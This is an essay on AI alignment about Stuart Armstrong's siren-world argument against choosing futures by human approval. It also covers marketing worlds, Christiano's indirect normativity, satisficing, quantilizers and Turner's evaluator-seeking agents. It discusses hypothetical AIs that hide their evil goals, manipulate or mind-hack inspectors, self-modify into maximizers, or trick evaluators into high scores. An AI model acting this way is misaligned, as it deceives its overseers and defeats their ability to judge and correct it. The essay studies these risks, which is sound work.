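# Siren worlds: Stuart Armstrong's objection to choosing futures by human approval

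## Choosing a future by asking what people would approve

A siren world is a possible future that is very bad but wins the approval of the people who inspect it because its faults are hidden. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, introduced the idea in April 2014 in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He was objecting to a way of giving an artificial intelligence its goals. People judge possible futures, and the machine brings about the one they like best, without its designers telling it what a good future is. Armstrong argued that a wide enough search of this kind ends at a future that is good at winning approval but may well be terrible in other respects.

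Choosing a future by asking what people would approve avoids having to define a good future, which is very hard.

### Why values are hard to write down

Writers on this problem usually describe an advanced AI's goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of affairs, with higher numbers for better states. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* does the same, and distinguishes agents with utility functions from reinforcement learning agents, which pursue a reward signal and may end up taking control of the signal itself.

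The function is hard to specify. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) called coding values directly into an agent very challenging, with a constant risk that mistakes will have serious consequences. This is partly because people's preferences are inconsistent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that the majority choice between the same two public health programmes flips when the description changes from lives saved to lives lost, so no single utility function can reproduce both choices.

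Another part is that people use words like "liberty" without being able to define them. In the thread under the 2014 post, Armstrong challenged a commenter to define liberty in code. The commenter thought this was a minor problem compared with building a powerful AI at all, since hundreds of millions of people use such words successfully. Armstrong answered that an AI's understanding of liberty is pointless unless the AI is also motivated to act on it. His answer holds up better today than his challenge, because language models can now discuss liberty at length, but that fluency doesn't determine what they will pursue.

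One way around the difficulty is to let an agent learn values as it develops, much as children do. Armstrong went on to examine this approach. Another way is indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal by what people would conclude under stated conditions, instead of listing the values. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

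The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the idea into a formula in *Indirect decision theory*. He supposes that a utility function U could describe his preferences, but that U probably has no simple specification, and that he would not know it if it had. So he defines it by a procedure:

U(w) = the verdict he would reach on world w once he had been through an idealized process of reflection.

A powerful AI should then take the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w) given a. The definition fits on one line because it leaves everything complicated about human values to the judge, so it can only be as good as the judge and the conditions of the reflection.

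### Christiano's 2012 proposal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to replace the English phrase "an idealized process of reflection" with mathematics that an AI could take as its goal.

The construction begins with a formal description of a particular human mind. Nobody has such a description, so Christiano defines it as the result of a brute-force search through possible descriptions, roughly one that favours simple candidates that fit the data about the person. He later called this a kind of idealized induction. Nobody has to carry out the search, because a definition can refer to the result of an impossibly long search, just as "the googolth digit of pi" refers to a definite digit that nobody has computed.

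Next, the definition places this person in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs. She can study, build tools and work through the philosophy that people today lack the time and ability to finish. Part of the motive was that, if catastrophe is close, it makes sense to work on avoiding it now and leave the philosophy to someone under less pressure.

Finally, the person produces an output, which can be a single number, and the AI uses it as its utility. The AI does not need to run the whole process. It only has to reason about what the output would probably be, as one can predict a friend's answer without asking. The number could depend on what the AI does if, for instance, the person inside models the outside world, including the AI, and bases her answer on what she finds. This possibility matters for Armstrong's objection.

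Early readers objected that the person has to be above some threshold of intelligence for the reflection to make progress, and that nobody knows where the threshold lies. They also worried that an AI that could not predict the output by reasoning might turn a great deal of the universe into computers to calculate it. Christiano did not regard the proposal as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible.

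### The scheme Armstrong attacks

Armstrong said that Christiano's indirect normativity inspired siren worlds, but his post sets up a simpler scheme than the construction above.

Suppose a superintelligent AI is evil, but its makers have constrained it so that it can only propose possible futures to human inspectors. Each future comes with an implementation pathway, a plan for bringing it about, which goes ahead if the inspectors approve. Armstrong assumes that implementation is perfect and deterministic, and that the constraints force the AI to carry out every step honestly. These generous assumptions rule out botched execution and broken promises, so any disaster would result from which future the inspectors saw and chose.

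He then removes the AI. If a terrible future that would pass inspection is possible at all, an exhaustive search through every possible future will come across it whether or not anyone designed it. What remains is a procedure:

1. Take a set of candidate futures, in the extreme case all of them.
2. Inspect each one and give it a score.
3. Select the future with the highest score.
4. Implement it perfectly.

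The score in step 2 comes from what Armstrong calls the inspection criteria. These include the inspectors' values and preferences, the questions they ask, the measures they use to summarise what they see, any automated checks, the way they follow up a suspicion, and any cunning plans they devise to find out what is really going on. The definition is deliberately broad. An inspector who hears the objection will want to add another check, but that check then becomes part of the inspection criteria, and the search selects for futures that pass it too.

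Let S(w) be the score that the inspection criteria give to a future w, and let V(w) be its true value. People want a future with high V, but the scheme picks the one with the highest S, so S is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. The objection applies only if S and V differ somewhere. Armstrong points out that perfect criteria would already contain a solution to the problem of value, so nobody would need the scheme. He expects a gap because the inspection criteria are far simpler than a whole future universe and can miss many of its features.

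Siren worlds are designed to exploit that gap. Armstrong also worried about marketing worlds, futures that score as high as possible on the inspection criteria and are bad only as a side effect.

### Who does the judging

"Approval" can mean the judgment of a present-day person who looks at a future and decides whether she likes it, or that of the person in Christiano's definition, who gives a verdict only after a very long period of reflection with vast resources. An argument that present-day people are easy to fool does not automatically apply to the person in Christiano's definition.

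The judges in Armstrong's post are "we", with the brains and tricks we have now, and he imagines himself and other LessWrong readers falling for the display. His inspector gazes at the siren world for hours, days, even years, and seems to gain a deeper understanding of what goodness is. But the extra time to think gives little protection, because the siren world supplies the material for all this reflection and confirms each new insight as it arrives.

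One commenter in the thread had never considered the verdict of a human looking through "a defined window process onto a world" to be a viable form of indirect normativity, or an alternative to CEV, and gave Armstrong's problem as the reason. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, in so far as those extrapolated wishes agree. In a window scheme, a human reacts to a finished world, so whoever or whatever picks the world can pick it for the reaction. CEV starts from people as they are and works forward to what they would want, and it has no step in which someone views a completed future and reacts to it.

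CEV has problems too. Yudkowsky thought that what we want was the easiest part of the problem to explain, and compared it to explaining why one wants to fly to London rather than how a Boeing 747 works. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) counted CEV among the candidates for a first-best solution that may be very difficult to implement, and took this as a reason to look for less ideal ones. In his reply to the window comment, Armstrong was likewise interested in the possibility that weaker searches, such as satisficing (taking an option that passes a threshold instead of the highest-scoring one), might make a window scheme usable.

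### Does the objection hit Christiano's proposal?

Christiano replied in the same thread that he did not recognise his proposal in the post. He wrote that his proposal used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to look for good worlds. He also thought it unclear why anyone would make a search more powerful than the evaluation if the search was part of a hypothetical process that defines "good".

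Siren worlds are dangerous because a superintelligence, or a search through every possible future, selects the world and a much weaker human inspector checks it. A definition can make the checker stronger. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano similarly argues that the reflective judge needs to be only as wise as the AI it guides, since a consequence that the AI cannot foresee cannot affect what the AI chooses. He also suggests having the judge assess actions, which are "close to home", instead of worlds. Worlds are vast, and to evaluate them people might have to think for so long that they became very different people.

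Armstrong replied that Christiano's post had only partly motivated his own, and that the issue was a general one about optimisation and search. He expected the search to be stronger than the evaluation because a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation requires someone to have more or less solved the problem of aligning an AI's values with ours. Christiano responded that when a hypothetical process serves as the definition of "good", neither the search nor the evaluation requires an AI.

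Christiano is right about the text of the 2012 proposal. Nothing in it ranks futures by how they look to an inspector, and Armstrong did not directly charge that it did, writing only that he had in mind "something like" the search in Christiano's indirect normativity. The rejoinder is also right about the computing required, because giving a hypothetical person a larger computer only adds a line to the definition, and nobody has to build the machine.

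But more computing power doesn't guarantee good judgement, so I think Armstrong's answer still has some force. Nobody has shown that a person who spent a subjective million years alone with unlimited resources would become wiser rather than strange. The AI in Christiano's proposal is still maximising a score that a judge assigns. The judge is protected because she can deliberate in isolation and doesn't have to look at anything the AI has chosen to show her. But if she models the outside world to score what the AI is doing there, the AI has a reason to manipulate what she sees. Whether that ends badly depends on how well she understands the danger by then. So the objection doesn't apply to the proposal as Christiano wrote it, but it does apply to one way the judge might choose to decide the score.

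### The complaint that nobody can search whole universes

Another commenter in the thread thought the discussion was unrealistic. Nobody can simulate a universe, or even an Earth-sized piece of one, so the commenter didn't see how anyone could search through possible futures. The commenter had found Christiano's write-up too abstract for the same reason, and could not see how to be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me".

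Armstrong gave two reasons for taking the scenario seriously. The first was that Christiano's original write-up has this problem, but that is hard to reconcile with Christiano's own account of what his searches were for, and Christiano is the better authority on it. The second doesn't depend on Christiano. People may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice it is about to make, glance at the result, and approve or disapprove. Armstrong conceded that this is closer to the original siren world problem, in which an AI decides what the humans see, than to a search problem. It requires only a single forecast for a person to judge, not a catalogue of universes.

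The commenter still objected that people should not have such an AI explore futures for them unless they can trust it to answer loosely worded requests. If they can trust it, they could ask it to learn the idea of the good from human culture and explain what it had learned. The reply was that this is true, and is one more argument against getting useful work out of an AI that is constrained but not friendly.

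I think a different commenter best answered the feasibility complaint. They argued that a literal search would never reach a siren world, or even a very good world, because there are far too many candidates. People are likely to build an AI that works out which future they would rate highest and goes straight to it, which amounts to programming the AI to design a future for their approval. On this reading, "search" means any process that pushes hard towards a high score, however few futures it examines. The feasibility complaint then counts only against a literal search through all possible worlds, and the worry about the score remains. The commenter who had raised the complaint feared something even simpler, an unfriendly AI that presents itself as friendly because manipulating people may be easier than fighting them.

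## What a search for approved futures selects

Armstrong starts his argument with a villain and then shows that it works without one. Here it is as a list of premises, where S is again a world's score and V its true value:

1. A future universe is far more complicated than any inspection criteria, so a world can score well while most of what happens in it goes unseen.
2. Some worlds with extremely low V therefore pass inspection.
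3. An exhaustive search reaches every possible world, including these.
4. The scheme implements whichever world has the highest S.
5. A world in which everything serves to raise S outscores a world in which people simply live well.
6. Nothing in the search protects the parts of V that inspectors can't see, so the top-scoring world may have very low V.

The scheme may therefore implement a terrible world. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that terrible worlds are among the candidates. The claim that the search is likely to pick one depends on premises 5 and 6, and most of the serious objections are to those two premises.

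### An evil AI with one choice to make

The evil AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show. It has hidden from its makers that it is evil, because doing so helps with almost any goal it might have. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, its task is to design a universe that passes inspection and contains as much misery as possible. In symbols, it looks for the world with the lowest V among those whose S is high enough to win approval.

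Armstrong gives no figures for how much misery could go unseen, but an invented example shows the scale. Suppose a universe has 10^24 inhabitants and the inspectors observe a billion of them at random. If one inhabitant in ten billion is in agony, there are a hundred trillion victims, but the inspectors have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one. This AI also knows how the inspectors will look, so it can hide the victims deliberately.

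The AI can also manipulate the people inspecting the world. If human minds are hackable in a crude sense, perhaps by a series of coloured flashes, the AI would fill the world with such hacks. Armstrong feared a subtler seduction for himself. The siren world at first looks complicated, wrong and a little frightening, but something in it seems to deserve a second look. The viewer looks closer and finds patterns that seem to confirm her ideas about a worthwhile life, even those she had never managed to put into words. Each time she investigates a doubt, she becomes more convinced that the AI understands her. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach.

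The ugly first impression makes the world more persuasive. People would be suspicious of a world that looked perfect at once, but a viewer who has argued herself out of her own doubts will think she reached the verdict herself. Armstrong invited readers who think they are immune to imagine watching someone else fall for it and being unable to help.

This scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has demonstrated a deception on that scale. But the argument requires only one possible world that would fool one particular set of inspectors.

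### Taking the AI away

An exhaustive search can reach such a world without an evil AI. Armstrong called the evil AI an intuition pump, a way to make the existence of siren worlds believable.

Even if siren worlds exist, a search might not choose one. A full search also turns up eutopias, worlds that are very attractive and actually very good, and Armstrong grants that these may well outnumber siren worlds. It seems easier to be happy than to be miserable while pretending to be happy, since a siren world needs a vast apparatus to conceal its misery. So someone who took the best-scoring world, or picked at random among the top contenders, might be more likely to get a eutopia than a siren world.

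This is why Armstrong turns to marketing worlds, which nobody designed to be bad. A marketing world contains whatever raises its score, and any misery in it is there because it improved the display or because preventing it would have taken effort away from the display. Armstrong uses the old example of wiring people's mouths into smiles, which demonstrates maximal happiness more reliably than making them happy does. People in a real eutopia don't keep announcing that they are happy in case a hypothetical observer is looking. They spend most of their time on things that would do nothing to impress that observer, which puts their world at a disadvantage when futures are selected for approval.

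### Happy people against puppets

Armstrong made the same point by asking which of two superintelligences could get a higher rating from a human observer. One looks after a population of independently happy people and does not aggressively compel them. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, so skilfully that outside observers can't detect the control. The observer rates both worlds on a scale X, which both superintelligences know.

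The answer follows from a simple mathematical argument that Armstrong leaves implicit. The rating depends only on a world's display, meaning everything the observer can see in it. Puppets can put on any display that free people would, as well as some that free people never would. The best puppet display therefore scores at least as high as the best free one, and strictly higher whenever the ideal display is one that free people wouldn't put on. If X rises with the number of people smiling, for example, free people will score lower than puppets that always smile, because even happy people sometimes frown over a crossword or grieve for a friend.

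The result depends on the assumption that nobody can detect the control. If X included a reliable test for puppetry, the puppets would fail it. But such a test would be a large part of what the inspectors were missing.

One commenter asked what separates a puppet from a person persuaded by reason. The commenter imagined people who learn, correctly, that their existence depends on looking appealing to the inspectors. They fill their society with flashing lights and do as they like out of sight. Nobody has lied to or threatened them. They would be better off without the bargain, but the commenter argued that a world built for show might still be a decent one.

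Armstrong replied that he didn't need a sharp line between persuasion and coercion. One can instead compare an AI that will "convince" its people to behave in any way required with an AI that won't sacrifice their happiness or sense of meaning to do so. The second AI is still at a disadvantage. The society with the flashing lights has the same disadvantage. It devotes only part of its life to the lights, so if inspectors respond to lights, a society that devoted everything to them would win approval over it.

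### Adding more checks

Armstrong expects marketing worlds to top every ranking, even with more careful inspection. He considers a layered procedure in which a summary measure filters the worlds, deeper automated checks examine those that remain, and a person takes a brief last look to make sure that nothing silly has happened. He argues that the layers only change which checks a misleading world has to pass.

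Adding checks does remove some bad worlds. A test that catches wired smiles, for example, removes the worlds with wired smiles. If three independent checks each missed one bad world in a thousand, together they would miss only one in a billion. That is excellent protection for someone who inspects a single world drawn at random, but poor protection in a search through every possible world, because the search will reach the bad worlds that all three checks miss and will choose one if it has the top score. The checks therefore protect less well as the search covers more worlds.

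### The cost of hiding misery

Another commenter took the point about concealment further using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. An AI that cares about human values in general will care about the inspector as a special case. A siren AI has to understand the inspector's values just as well, but its goals must also include some concept of seduction, and it needs puppets that pass for real people under long observation. So the siren world may well require a longer program, and the commenter thought this made the siren AI scenario unlikely.

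Armstrong replied that complexity was not relevant. Siren worlds are rare, but they are a threat because they score so high. A search for the highest-scoring future can find one, just as someone who checks every lottery ticket will find the winner, even if it is one in a hundred million.

The reply is right about an exhaustive search, but it fits marketing worlds better than siren worlds. A marketing world has the top score by definition, whereas a siren world only has to pass, and its hidden misery doesn't raise its score. If the misery and its concealment use up resources, a marketing world that uses the same resources on its display will rank above the siren world. Siren worlds are therefore most dangerous when something hostile chooses what the inspectors see. The reply also assumes that the search goes far enough to reach a siren world, which it might not if it began with the simplest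 worlds and stopped early.

### Values that come as a package

A commenter who accepted siren worlds thought marketing worlds made no sense, because the things people value are so closely connected. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will get an aerodynamic one even if they forget to mention aerodynamics, because an equally good brick-shaped car would take more work. Similarly, a society with freedom, education, fairly distributed wealth and sexual equality would probably have little crime and few unwanted pregnancies, whether or not anyone had listed these as goals.

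The commenter's first example was a request for low rates of abortion, which was supposed to bring less poverty and sexism. Armstrong answered that it would bring a world with no conception, or possibly no humans. The commenter tightened the request to a low percentage of conceptions ending in abortion, in liberal societies where birth control and abortion are freely available. This fixes the example, but only because Armstrong had pointed out the loophole. Someone else found a loophole in the car example: the AI could remove the air, in some way that didn't count against the car's efficiency.

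A commenter objected that total control is incompatible with liberty, which people would surely ask for. The commenter also said that the argument needed an all-powerful genie, since human nature isn't infinitely malleable and a society takes time and cooperation to build. Armstrong's main reply was that a marketing world is optimised only to convince people to choose it, so it would lack real liberty wherever that interfered with the appearance of liberty. He took discreet but total control to be the default in such a world, because the more control an AI has over how people look and behave, the better it can make the world look. He added that the AI need only be all-powerful compared with humans.

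The car example works because it assumes a test drive, where air resistance slows a brick-shaped car whatever anyone thinks of it. A judge who had only the brochure would reward good photographs. Bundling therefore protects people to the extent that inspection resembles a test drive, and in Armstrong's scheme the inspectors choose a world before it exists.

How strongly values come bundled is partly an empirical question, and another comment proposed measuring it by giving the AI only half of the requirements and counting how often its answers satisfy the other half. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the test can only withhold requirements that people know how to write down, and the worry is about the ones they don't. A result from a weak search might also fail to carry over to a strong one.

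### Auditing the design

In the original story, the AI presents a design for a world. One commenter suggested requiring the design in an open-source format, so that people or other AIs could read it and find out whether the inhabitants are free or are puppets that only appear free.

An audit is one more check, but it examines what produces the display rather than the display itself, and that is where puppets differ from people. However, the design may be too large and too well disguised for an audit to work. In a comment on Armstrong's later post on the same site, *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), Kaj Sotala suggested that one could detect many terrible worlds by checking whether they contain immense amounts of suffering, given a reasonable definition of suffering. Armstrong answered that this seems hard in a deliberately obfuscated world, and perhaps impossible if a superintelligence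 did the obfuscating. Sotala agreed, but thought it was still easier than working out human values first and then checking whether a world satisfies them.

Auditors could do better by rejecting any design they can't follow, which would leave the designer to make it understandable. This is the most promising objection because it shrinks the set of candidates instead of adding another test for the search to exploit. But a good future universe is also vast and complicated, so a strict auditor would reject most eutopias as well.

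### When looking is enough to persuade

In the cases so far, the inspectors could reject a future, but a later comment under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a case in which their verdict doesn't matter. Suppose that people use an honest predictor to help with a small decision, such as which shoe to lace first, and the inspector sees only a picture of a random spot on the Earth's surface. The picture shows a billboard with a very persuasive argument and instructions for building a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The inspector follows the instructions, and the new AI covers the Earth with billboards and turns the rest of the universe into paperclips.

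The forecast is accurate because someone read it. A billboard in the forecast led the inspector to build the machine, and building the machine led to the billboards. A predictor that worked out what would happen if nobody saw its output would avoid this loop.

It would not deal with the same commenter's other example, which is about whether to buy stock in a small AI company that will use the money to build a paperclip maximizer several years later. That machine can reason that it is more likely to exist if the inspectors like what they see of its future, and that it can make its future look good while giving up very little. So the machine can build a marketing world even when the predictor is honest and nobody has asked for one.

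### Harms that nobody could explain

In all these cases an honest guide could have told the inspectors what was wrong. In 2019 Armstrong asked whether a world could be bad in a way that no explanation would reveal. He used the term "hellworld" for a world of very low value by human standards, such as one in which large numbers of simulated people are tortured.

Armstrong first argued that an indescribable hellworld seems possible. Only a finite set of things can be described to people, and a much smaller set can be described without fundamentally changing their values. When a commenter asked for evidence of the second claim, he asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. There is no reason to think that every world outside that set is good, so a powerful AI could presumably build a hellworld whose hellish parts were too complex to describe.

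A trustworthy AI, one that always speaks in ways that increase people's understanding, could still summarize what is wrong with a bad world. Human values are underdefined and changeable, so people need some procedure that settles what their values are before they can call a world bad. The procedure might look for values that stay fixed, combine conflicting ones, or extrapolate as CEV does. The AI could then name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced it. If it could not do even this, Armstrong doubted that the world would be violating human values at all, and he called the idea "almost definitionally impossible".

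One commenter tried to construct a counterexample: a pain far worse than any known, felt only by animals and people who cannot speak, in a world that otherwise looks like ours. Armstrong pointed out that the commenter had just described it. The commenter then compared the problem to Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove every true statement. Armstrong said this was what he feared and he was trying to see whether the concept made sense.

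His conclusion depends on the view that human values derive from humans. Someone who thinks good and bad are independent of what people value, or would come to value, could still believe in a harm that no summary would capture. On his view, a siren world is bad for reasons people could understand, at least in outline, if an honest source pointed them out.

Armstrong thought that a trustworthy AI acting as a debater or devil's advocate could steer people away from hellworlds. He was very sceptical about getting such an AI, and thought that anyone who did would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI safe. The AI's summary of a future is useful only if the AI is trustworthy, because a dishonest one could call a eutopia a hellworld and the inspectors could not check the claim.

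## How many futures to search and when to stop

Armstrong's own remedy, in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, was to search less hard. He thought that the inspection criteria roughly match what people value and become dangerous only when a search maximises the score. So he kept the inspectors and changed the rule for picking a world. He hoped a weaker rule would usually lead to an acceptable world, one that inspectors would call good enough and that is in fact good.

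### Four weaker searches

The simplest rule, called satisficing, is to set a threshold and pick at random among all the worlds that pass it. This requires a way to sample evenly from those worlds. Armstrong expected the rule to produce a world of positive value, because siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific conditions, so they are rare and a random pick will usually miss them.

Best-of-N search draws N worlds at random and takes the one with the highest score. Armstrong thought that a thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren or marketing worlds, but no good worlds either. He guessed that finding good worlds would take at least a trillion draws. A larger sample contains better worlds but is also more likely to contain one that fools the inspectors.

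A commenter called Lumifer suggested looking at worlds one at a time and taking the first that passes. Armstrong agreed that this was better than best-of-N and added it to his post. This method gives the same odds as picking at random from all passing worlds, without having to find them all first. But the search stops at the first adequate world, even if a much better one would have come next.

Armstrong's remaining proposal takes its candidate futures from real choices. Suppose people face 25 yes-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which of 25 very different AIs to turn on, or which stocks to buy and which charities to support. These decisions combine into 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible futures, and people choose the one that scores best. They need a reliable forecast for each combination and a fast way to inspect it, since a person who spent one minute on each future,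 without sleeping, would need about 64 years.

Armstrong thought so few futures were unlikely to include a marketing world by chance. They are also much more likely to include an acceptable world than 33 million random ones, because they depend on decisions that people think matter. A commenter suggested the related reason that people act on their values, so the futures they are likely to bring about already reflect those values to some extent.

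The proposal works only if none of the AIs optimizes for the inspection criteria, a proviso Armstrong called "absolutely crucial". An AI that did so would shape its own future to win approval, and a short list would then offer no protection. The proviso is hard to check when the decisions are about which AIs to turn on. It can also fail when no AI is on the list, as with the investment that funds a paperclip maximizer years later, because no human could trace every chain of events that starts from a small choice.

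### Working the numbers

In the thread, Armstrong supposed that 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, and suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds at random. He invented these frequencies to illustrate the idea, and they don't fit his own guess that a trillion (10^12) worlds might be enough.

He also assumed that a siren or marketing world comes top whenever the sample contains one. The chance that best-of-N picks a bad winner is then

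1 − (1 − 10^-120)^N,

which is close to N × 10^-120 as long as N is far below 10^120.

| Worlds drawn | Acceptable worlds expected | Chance of no acceptable world | Chance of a bad winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^100 | 1 | 37% | 10^-20 |
| 10^101 | 10 | 0.005% | 10^-19 |
| 10^102 | 100 | negligible | 10^-18 |
| 10^119 | 10^19 | negligible | 10% |
| 10^120 | 10^20 | negligible | 63% |

Armstrong's example has a huge safe range between a search too small to find anything and one large enough to be dangerous, but only because he set his two frequencies a factor of 10^20 apart.

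Another commenter compared the search to a machine with a button. Each press simulates a new future, and the person can stop at any time and take the best one so far. When should she stop? Suppose an acceptable world is worth 1, finding nothing is worth 0, and a siren or marketing world is worth −L. The expected value of drawing N worlds is approximately

1 − e^(−N/10^100) − (1 + L) × N/10^120,

and it is highest at N = 10^100 × ln(10^20/(1 + L)). If a bad world is exactly as bad as an acceptable one is good, she should draw about 4.5 × 10^101 worlds. If it is a million times worse, she should draw about 3.2 × 10^101, which is hardly any fewer. Only when L approaches 10^20 does the answer change completely, and then she shouldn't press the button at all.

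With Lumifer's rule, the length of the search doesn't matter. Any world that passes has about a 10^-20 chance of being bad, because that is the ratio of bad worlds to acceptable ones. One commenter made a similar objection to Armstrong's figures, arguing that searching less can't improve the odds because a small random sample has, on average, the same proportions as a large one. That is correct for Lumifer's rule and for a random pick among passing worlds, but not for best-of-N, where one misleading world beats any number of acceptable ones and a larger sample is more likely to contain it.

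On Armstrong's account, a higher threshold makes a horrific world more likely, which one commenter noticed and found counterintuitive. It follows from his assumptions, since a stricter threshold removes acceptable worlds but leaves the marketing worlds in place. If a demanding threshold left 1 world in 10^119 acceptable while bad ones stayed at 1 in 10^120, the first world to pass would be bad about 9% of the time.

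### When bad worlds are common

One commenter doubted that bad worlds are rare. Getting an AI to share human values is hard, so possible futures may contain many more AIs with almost the right values than AIs with exactly the right values. A future run by an almost-right AI might look like a siren or marketing world and be just as bad. If such worlds are ten times as common as acceptable ones, 10 out of every 11 passing worlds are bad, so a random pick from them has about a 91% chance of being bad, as does the first world that passes.

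This objection is serious because it undermines Armstrong's reason for expecting misleading worlds to be rare. A siren world has to meet very specific conditions to hide its misery, but a world with a botched AI looks good simply because its makers were trying to make it good. How safe satisficing is depends on the ratio of misleading worlds to good ones. Nobody knows that ratio, so the objection doesn't prove that satisficing fails.

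Satisficing also fails if a hostile AI supplies the candidates. Armstrong conceded to a commenter that people would then be in at least as much trouble as with maximizing, and probably more. A likely reason is that a world that only has to pass can devote less to looking good and more to misery. Lumifer's rule has the same weakness, since the AI can ensure that the first passing world is terrible.

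### An AI that aims for "good enough"

In all four searches, people apply the stopping rule. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong had already argued against relying on a rule built into the AI, which would have it pursue its goal up to a certain level and then stop.

He considered a satisficer, an agent that aims only for a set level of expected utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But a maximizer, which always takes the best option, can expect at least as much utility as an agent that sometimes settles for less. So a satisficer that can rewrite its own code can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer.

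A commenter called BruceyB gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so she expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and wait for the 10, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore meets her target by becoming a maximizer before the show starts.

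The example depends on how one defines a satisficer. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, the extra paperclip is worth nothing to her, so she gains nothing from the rewrite. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It might not fill the universe with paperclips, but it might obsessively count its paperclips to make sure they are all there. Another commenter observed that Sally needs no rewrite if she can choose her whole strategy in advance, because she can plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would behave like a maximizer from the start.

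A satisficer has no reason to rewrite itself if it already meets its target as it is. The more general problem is that "good enough" doesn't determine what the agent does when several actions reach the target, and one of those actions may be to build or become a maximizer. Picking at random among the worlds that pass avoids this problem because it specifies how to choose among them.

### Quantilizers

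While at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Jessica Taylor developed a version of satisficing with a mathematical guarantee. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the best 10%.

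MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee: a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof is short. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Drawing from only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply an action's probability by 1/q at most, so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

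Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function. If human-like actions cause a catastrophe once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand times. Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more expected utility while staying within this bound for every possible cost function.

With Armstrong's numbers, suppose the trusted distribution is a random draw from all worlds and each siren or marketing world has a cost of 1. At q = 10^-100, the quantilizer draws almost entirely from acceptable worlds, and its chance of drawing a siren or marketing world is at most 10^-120/10^-100 = 10^-20. This matches Lumifer's rule. At q = 10^-101, it draws from roughly the best tenth of the acceptable worlds, and the bound rises to 10^-19, as in best-of-N with 10^101 draws. At q = 10^-120, the bound is 1, so it gives no protection.

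The guarantee doesn't protect Armstrong's scheme from the botched-AI objection. If bad worlds are ten times as common as acceptable ones, the bound on the probability of getting a bad world at q = 10^-100 is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A quantilizer's advantage is that it can start from something better than random universes. If the trusted distribution consists of sensible human plans, a modest q may be enough to find a good one.

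A quantilizer is also less likely to hand its decisions to a maximizer. Building a maximizer may be an effective way to reach a threshold, but if people would rarely do it, the quantilizer will rarely do it too. One critic argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer with only log2(1/q) bits to specify its strategy. Counting bits is a useful way to measure how hard each rule searches. 25 yes-no decisions allow 25 bits of choice, and q = 10^-100 allows about 332. But the critic's argument doesn't refute the cost bound, which depends on the distribution as well as on q.

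The bound applies to one decision and weakens quickly over several. If q is 1/8, a single draw can multiply expected harm by 8, but two independent draws can multiply it by 64 when the harm comes from the combination of actions. Taylor's example is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a particular sequence of them could be the code of a dangerous AI. Independent quantilization wouldn't produce that sequence, but the example shows why one can't assess each decision's harm separately and add up the results.

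Ordinary actions might also be riskier than they look. If small choices often have enormous good or bad effects later, the trusted distribution already has a high expected harm, which its expected benefits offset. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefits. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build. However, people can build a rough version by sampling many answers from a language model trained to imitate people and picking at random from the best tenth.

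### Agents that want a good verdict

Satisficers and quantilizers limit how hard an AI pushes for a high score. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that designers shouldn't make the score an AI's goal at all.

Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds, and they build it to find plans that an evaluator expects to produce many diamonds. If they succeed, the AI's goal will be high evaluations, and diamonds will matter only as a way to get them. It will prefer a plan that tricks the evaluator into a huge estimate to one that produces a lot of diamonds. Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second child's goal gives him a reason to look for ways to fool her.

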